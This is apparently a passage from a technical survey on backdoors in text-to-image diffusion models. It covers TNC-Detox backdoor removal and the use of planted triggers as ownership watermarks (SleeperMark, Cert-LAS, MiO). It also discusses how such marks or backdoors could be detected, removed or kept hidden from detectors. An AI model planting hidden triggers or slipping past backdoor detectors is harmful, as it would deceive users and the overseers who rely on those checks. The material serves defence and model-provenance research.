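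Wang and colleagues' removal method, TNC-Detox, retrains the backdoored model on pictures from a separate clean model and doesn't require knowing the trigger. A language model expands a single flagged prompt into 100 longer versions that keep the original wording, and therefore the trigger. The clean model generates a picture for each version. The backdoored model then trains on these pictures with the triggered prompts, using only the range of denoising steps in which the detector found the disturbance. An additional loss pushes the model's predictions for the clean pictures away from those for its own poisoned ones. The training takes 50 updates, or about three minutes on an A100 graphics card.

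The table compares it with UCE and ReFACT, two methods that edit a concept in the weights, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each cell gives the remaining attack success rate and the FID on clean prompts, measured against a clean model's images.

| Model | BadT2I, character | BadT2I, sentence | EvilEdit | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 100%, 39.3 | 100%, 41.2 | 46.8%, 36.3 | 92.9%, 54.8 |
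| ReFACT | 0.5%, 39.4 | 74.5%, 41.2 | 37.3%, 36.8 | 81.7%, 54.8 |
| UCE | 0.8%, 128.5 | 0.1%, 46.7 | 0.6%, 112.4 | 91.4%, 73.3 |
| TNC-Detox | 0%, 43.5 | 0%, 46.6 | 4%, 44.4 | 2%, 35.1 |

UCE maps the trigger to an empty text. This stops EvilEdit's trigger from producing a zebra, but it gives the model no replacement content and badly degrades its ordinary images. TNC-Detox removes the backdoor more reliably, but it raised FID by 11% to 22% for three of the four backdoors. The average FID still improved slightly, from 42.9 for the backdoored models to 42.4, but only because DreamBooth had damaged its model so much that retraining improved it.

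After the repair, putting the BadT2I trigger into a prompt up to five times activated the backdoor in at most about 0.1% of cases. Searching the repaired model for new triggers would be a more demanding test. When An and colleagues did this for noise triggers, they found that an apparently clean model still had another pattern that produced the target. A repaired text-to-image model could have the same weakness, which repeating the old trigger wouldn't reveal.

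## Backdoor triggers as ownership marks

The owner of an image generator can plant a backdoor on purpose, to recognise stolen copies. The owner picks a secret trigger and a target, and trains the model to link them before releasing it. The training works as it does in an attack. If the owner later suspects that a model is a copy, they send it the trigger and check whether the target appears, which would be evidence of where the model came from. Chou and colleagues suggested using noise triggers this way. Text triggers are more practical, because a hosted service accepts prompts but usually generates its own noise.

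### Marks that need no trigger

In Stable Signature, which Fernandez and colleagues introduced in 2023, the owner fine-tunes the image decoder so that every output contains a hidden message. The owner can then identify a single picture found online. A trigger mark leaves ordinary pictures unmarked, but the owner can use it only to identify models they can query.

Zhao, Pang and colleagues tried both kinds in *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models* (2023). For models that take no text prompt, they hid a string of bits in every training picture and trained a separate network to read it. With a 64-bit string, this network read 99.9% of the bits in generated pictures correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 98% after fine-tuning and above 91% after pruning. Longer strings made the pictures worse, though less so at higher resolution. The method also requires training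 the generator from scratch, which is too expensive for a large text-to-image model.

Stable Signature avoids that drawback, but the mark is only in the decoder, so a thief can replace the decoder with another one from the internet and keep the rest of the model.

### A rare prompt and a chosen picture

For Stable Diffusion, Zhao and colleagues linked the prompt "[V]" to a chosen picture, such as a QR code with the owner's address. They fine-tuned the model on this one pair. With $\tilde x$ for the picture, $\tilde x_t$ for its noisy version, $\tilde c$ for the encoded prompt and $\theta_0$ for the original weights, they minimised

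$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat x_\theta(\tilde x_t,t,\tilde c)-\tilde x\|^2+\lambda\|\theta-\theta_0\|_1$$

Here $\hat x_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the finished picture. The second term penalises changes to the weights. Without it, the model gradually lost the ability to draw detailed pictures for other prompts. When $\lambda$ was too large, the model produced a QR code that no phone could scan. A value of 0.001 gave a readable code and reasonable pictures. Training took 15 minutes on four graphics cards and needed none of the original data, so an owner could give each customer's copy a different mark, like a serial number.

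To check ownership, the owner types "[V]" and scans the code the model generates. Adding "[V]" to a longer prompt doesn't produce the code, so users are unlikely to see it by accident. When Zhao and colleagues used "a photo of [V]" as the trigger instead, the ordinary words in it made the model's other pictures worse.

Liu, Li and colleagues put the trigger inside a normal prompt in *Watermarking Diffusion Model* (2023). They fine-tuned the whole model on a mixture of clean prompt-image pairs and triggered prompts paired with the owner's picture. Their simpler method, NaiveWM, inserts a rare word such as "ikun" after a random word of the prompt. With their other method, FixedWM, the model produces the owner's picture only when the trigger is in a fixed position, which makes the watermark harder to activate by chance.

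In 2023, Peng and colleagues put the mark in the diffusion process. Their model learns a second process for the mark alongside the ordinary one, much as a BadDiffusion model does for its target. *Dynamic watermarks in images generated by diffusion models* (2025) uses the same idea to store a QR code in a latent diffusion model. A secret key shifts the noisy latents, and training adds a loss for this shifted process to the usual loss. The shift must be large enough for the model to distinguish these latents from normal ones. The owner recovers the code by running the shifted process in reverse, which a customer of a hosted service normally can't do.

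### A mark that survives fine-tuning

Thieves often adapt a model before they use it. *Robustness of Watermarking on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) found that existing marks resisted direct attempts to evade detection but were vulnerable to fine-tuning. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) designed *SleeperMark*, a trigger mark meant to survive fine-tuning.

They first train an encoder that turns a 48-bit message into a small, fixed change $\delta$ to an image's latent, and a decoder that reads the message back. They then fine-tune some of the denoiser's attention layers. With $\hat z(y)$ for the model's estimate of the finished latent from prompt $y$, $\hat z_f(y)$ for a frozen copy's estimate, and $y_{tr}$ for the prompt with the trigger at the start, the loss is

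$$\mathbb E\Big[0.02\,w_t\|\hat z(y_{tr})-\hat z_f(y_{tr})-\delta\|^2+(1-w_t)\|\hat z(y_{tr})-\hat z_f(y_{tr})\|^2+\|\hat z(y)-\hat z_f(y)\|^2\Big]$$

The weight $w_t$ is close to 0 at the noisiest steps, 0.5 at step 250 and about 0.9 at the end of sampling. The trigger, "\*[Z]&", therefore adds the message only in the last steps, without changing the layout of the picture, which still shows what the prompt describes.

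The owner generates pictures with the trigger, decodes the bits and compares them with the 48-bit message. If an unmarked picture gave random bits, at least 41 would match by chance about three times in ten million. One picture with that many matches could therefore be enough to meet a one-in-a-million threshold for false matches.

Wang and colleagues compared marks on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The detection columns give the share of pictures that passed a threshold set to allow at most one false alarm in a million. AquaLoRA also marks every output, but its mark is in the denoiser.

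| Mark | FID | Detected at first | After LoRA, 2,000 steps | After DreamBooth, 1,000 steps | After ControlNet, 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.24 | – | – | – | – |
| Stable Signature | 16.55 | 99.8% | – | – | – |
| AquaLoRA | 16.86 | 98.0% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| QR code (Zhao and colleagues) | 19.07 | 88.3% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| SleeperMark | 16.72 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 93.4% | 95.5% |

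The LoRA column is for rank 80, but results at ranks from 20 to 640 were similar. After JPEG compression, SleeperMark was still detected in 99.6% of pictures, compared with 63.3% for Stable Signature. Added noise lowered SleeperMark's detection rate to 88.9%. Replacing the image decoder hardly affected SleeperMark but made Stable Signature's message unreliable.

The supplement to *SleeperMark* (2025) suggests that the QR code disappears because the model learns it from a single picture, as it would learn a new personal concept, and later training overwrites it as it does other such concepts. SleeperMark's trigger has the same effect whatever the prompt describes, so new subjects and styles interfere with it less. This would also help explain why BadT2I's patch, which its developers trained with many different captions, was hard to remove by ordinary fine-tuning.

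Qi, Li and colleagues got similar results in *Cert-LAS* (2026). In their tests, SleeperMark's detection rate was still 98.8% after 1,000 steps of DreamBooth, and at least 98.4% after 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning on four datasets. Two people worked on both papers, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

Other designs are also moving away from a single fixed picture. *RoMa* (Xie, Min and colleagues, 2025) presents another model mark meant to survive fine-tuning. *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (2026) uses one trigger word and a vocabulary of 16 watermark words so that the prompt determines the hidden message. It also combines the mark with access control.

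### The ownership test as statistics

Suppose the owner sends 20 secret queries, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of matching each one by accident. If the queries are independent, the probability of five or more matches is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{20}\binom{20}{k}0.01^k\,0.99^{20-k}\approx 1.4\times10^{-6}$$

With an assumed 1% chance of an accidental match, five or more matches would occur about 1.4 times in a million. If the true chance is 5%, they would occur about 2.6 times in a thousand, almost 2,000 times as often. The owner therefore has to measure the accidental match rate on unrelated models, using the same matching rule.

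Independence is harder to guarantee. If all 20 queries use the same trigger, an unrelated model that happens to respond to it may match every time. The chance of a false accusation is then the chance that a model responds this way, however many pictures the owner generates. In SleeperMark, all pictures share one trigger, one message and one decoder, so 5,000 detected pictures aren't 5,000 independent pieces of evidence about the model's origin. An owner could instead use 20 unrelated triggers with randomly chosen targets. Struppek and colleagues planted 32 backdoors in one text encoder, so planting 20 should be feasible.

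A false-alarm rate of one in a million for pictures doesn't imply the same rate for models. Testing 300 unrelated models with no false matches would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of such models would match. Nobody can test millions of independently trained generators, so a claim of one in a million for models has to rest on the random choice of triggers and messages.

The owner must also fix the queries in advance. Otherwise, someone could privately try 2,000 prompts on a rival's model, each with a 1% chance of a match, and find about 20 that match. If they knew the random seeds and the sampler was deterministic, they could repeat those 20 in front of a judge and get a perfect score. Optimisation would find matches more efficiently, although the unplanted noise triggers that Jiang and colleagues found in clean models produced only solid colours or noise.

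### What a match proves, and false claims

A match that passes these checks is good evidence that the suspect model was derived from the marked one. It doesn't show who took the model or whether they broke a licence, since many licences allow fine-tuning. A separate mark in each customer's copy could show which copy leaked.

A thief can also mount an ambiguity attack by planting a second mark in the stolen copy and claiming to be the original owner. Both triggers then work on that copy, so testing the triggers alone can't settle the dispute. Comparing the two parties' models could help, because the real owner's mark should appear in both models and the thief's only in the stolen copy. The comparison fails if the thief has removed the owner's mark.

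A dated commitment gives better protection. Before releasing the model, the owner writes down the triggers, targets, seeds, matching rule and number of matches required, and publishes a hash of the document. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but anyone can later use it to check that the document hasn't changed. The date matters as much as the hash, because a false claimant could search a public model for matches and then commit to them.

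A public test also reveals the trigger, and anyone with a copy of the model can then train it to ignore that trigger. Qi and colleagues therefore assume a trusted authority that obtains the suspect model and tests it with the owner's private information. An owner with several marks could also keep some of them secret.

### Marks on pictures

An artist who doesn't control a model can still mark their pictures to find out whether someone has personalized the model on them. DIAGNOSIS, presented at ICLR in 2024, applies a barely noticeable warp to the pictures. A model fine-tuned on them tends to reproduce the warp in its output. The artist trains a classifier to recognise the warp, generates pictures with the suspect model and tests whether the share that shows the warp is too high to be chance. Silent Branding spreads logos by the same mechanism.

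The artist doesn't control the training, so the watermark has to be easy to learn. *FT-Shield* (2023) includes the diffusion model's fine-tuning loss when it optimises the watermark, so that a model will learn it early, even in a short fine-tune. Because textual inversion, DreamBooth and LoRA may each leave a different trace, FT-Shield combines several detectors.

A classifier might react to an artist's usual textures as well as to the warp, and would then wrongly flag a model trained on another artist's similar pictures. A fair test therefore needs a comparison group of models personalized on unmarked pictures in the same style. If a hidden mark can also spread from one model to another through generated pictures, as Jang and colleagues' logos did, a match would show that the artist's pictures influenced the model, but not that its developer had ever used them.

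Like Nightshade's changes, the artist's mark has to be faint enough not to spoil the picture, so someone who wants to evade the test can try to remove it by cleaning the pictures before training.

### Would a defence remove the mark?

A defence that removes unknown backdoors can't distinguish those planted by a model's owner from those planted by an attacker. In the earlier experiments on noise triggers, Elijah found and removed BadDiffusion backdoors. It would almost certainly remove an ownership mark planted with BadDiffusion too, because the mark would be the same kind of backdoor. A platform that cleaned every model it hosted would erase such marks along with the attacks.

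Marks with text triggers are harder for a thief to remove, because most removal methods need the trigger or at least one suspicious prompt. But the owner supplies such a prompt when testing the model. A thief who runs the model as a hosted service can screen incoming prompts, refuse the odd ones and use them to remove the mark. Qi and colleagues measured how easily a thief could notice two of the marks. They used a small language model to find words that were surprising in context, then compared pictures generated with and without those words.

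| Mark | Suspicion score, prompt | Suspicion score, pictures |
|---|---|---|
| QR code (Zhao and colleagues) | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| SleeperMark | 95.8% | 2.5% |

SleeperMark's pictures look normal by this measure, but its trigger looks as strange as the other one. The prompt scores need some caution because the published formula must be incomplete. It allows no score below 50%, yet the paper reports 12.5% for its own method. Qi and colleagues also don't report scores for ordinary prompts with unusual names, which a real filter would have to let through.

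The detectors for malicious backdoors might well miss SleeperMark. NaviT2I measures only the first sampling step, when SleeperMark's training keeps the triggered model close to the frozen copy. UFID checks for pictures that stay similar when the prompt changes, but SleeperMark's pictures follow the prompt. TNC-Detect is more likely to catch it because it also checks later steps. A direct experiment would be to run TNC-Detox on a SleeperMark model, once with the trigger and once without it, and count how many of the 48 bits survive.

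An attacker can also change the weights directly. Qi and colleagues found that random changes to a model marked with SleeperMark had to reach size 0.009 before detection dropped noticeably, but a change of 0.0003 was enough in the most damaging direction. This is a worst case, because finding that direction seems to require the owner's trigger and decoder. Still, it shows that a mark that survives ordinary fine-tuning may not survive deliberate removal.

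### Replacing the trigger

Qi and colleagues' own method, Cert-LAS, trains the generator so that a second diffusion model, used as a private classifier, rates its pictures for "a photo of a cat" as very slightly more like dogs, though people still see cats. The method has no trigger that a filter could catch. To test a suspect model, the verifier compares how often the classifier assigns the planted label to the suspect's pictures and to those of an unmarked reference model.

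The verifier also adds random noise to the suspect's weights many times and averages the results. This smoothing makes small, targeted changes to the weights much less effective. The table gives detection rates after such changes, by total size.

| Size of change | QR code | SleeperMark | Cert-LAS, no smoothing | Cert-LAS, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 78.1% | 99.9% | 0% | 100% |
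| 0.4 | 0% | 86.1% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 6.0% | 0% | 98.4% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96.5% |

Without smoothing, Cert-LAS is the weakest of the marks in this test. Smoothing requires access to the weights, so Cert-LAS loses its main advantage when the thief offers the model only through a website. Qi and colleagues prove that verification succeeds after any change to the weights within a certain radius, but a thief can make a larger change.

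The statistical test could also flag an innocent model. It checks whether the suspect gives the planted answer significantly more often than the reference model does. Two unrelated generators will rarely produce cats in exactly the same way, so with enough pictures even a small difference could become significant. A fairer test would compare the suspect with the spread among many unrelated models. The experiments also used a frozen copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the classifier, which anyone can download, so an owner would need a private one.

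*Membership is Ownership* (2026) tests whether a suspect model has memorised training pictures that the owner kept private. The method, MiO, also requires the suspect to differ clearly from public reference models, and both tests must give a p-value below one in a million. The paper reports that MiO remains reliable after fine-tuning and changes to the weights. MiO plants no trigger, so there is none to find, and the pictures the model generates are unaffected. But the pictures used as evidence must be private, because if a rival could have collected them from the web, a match would only show that both models had learned from them.
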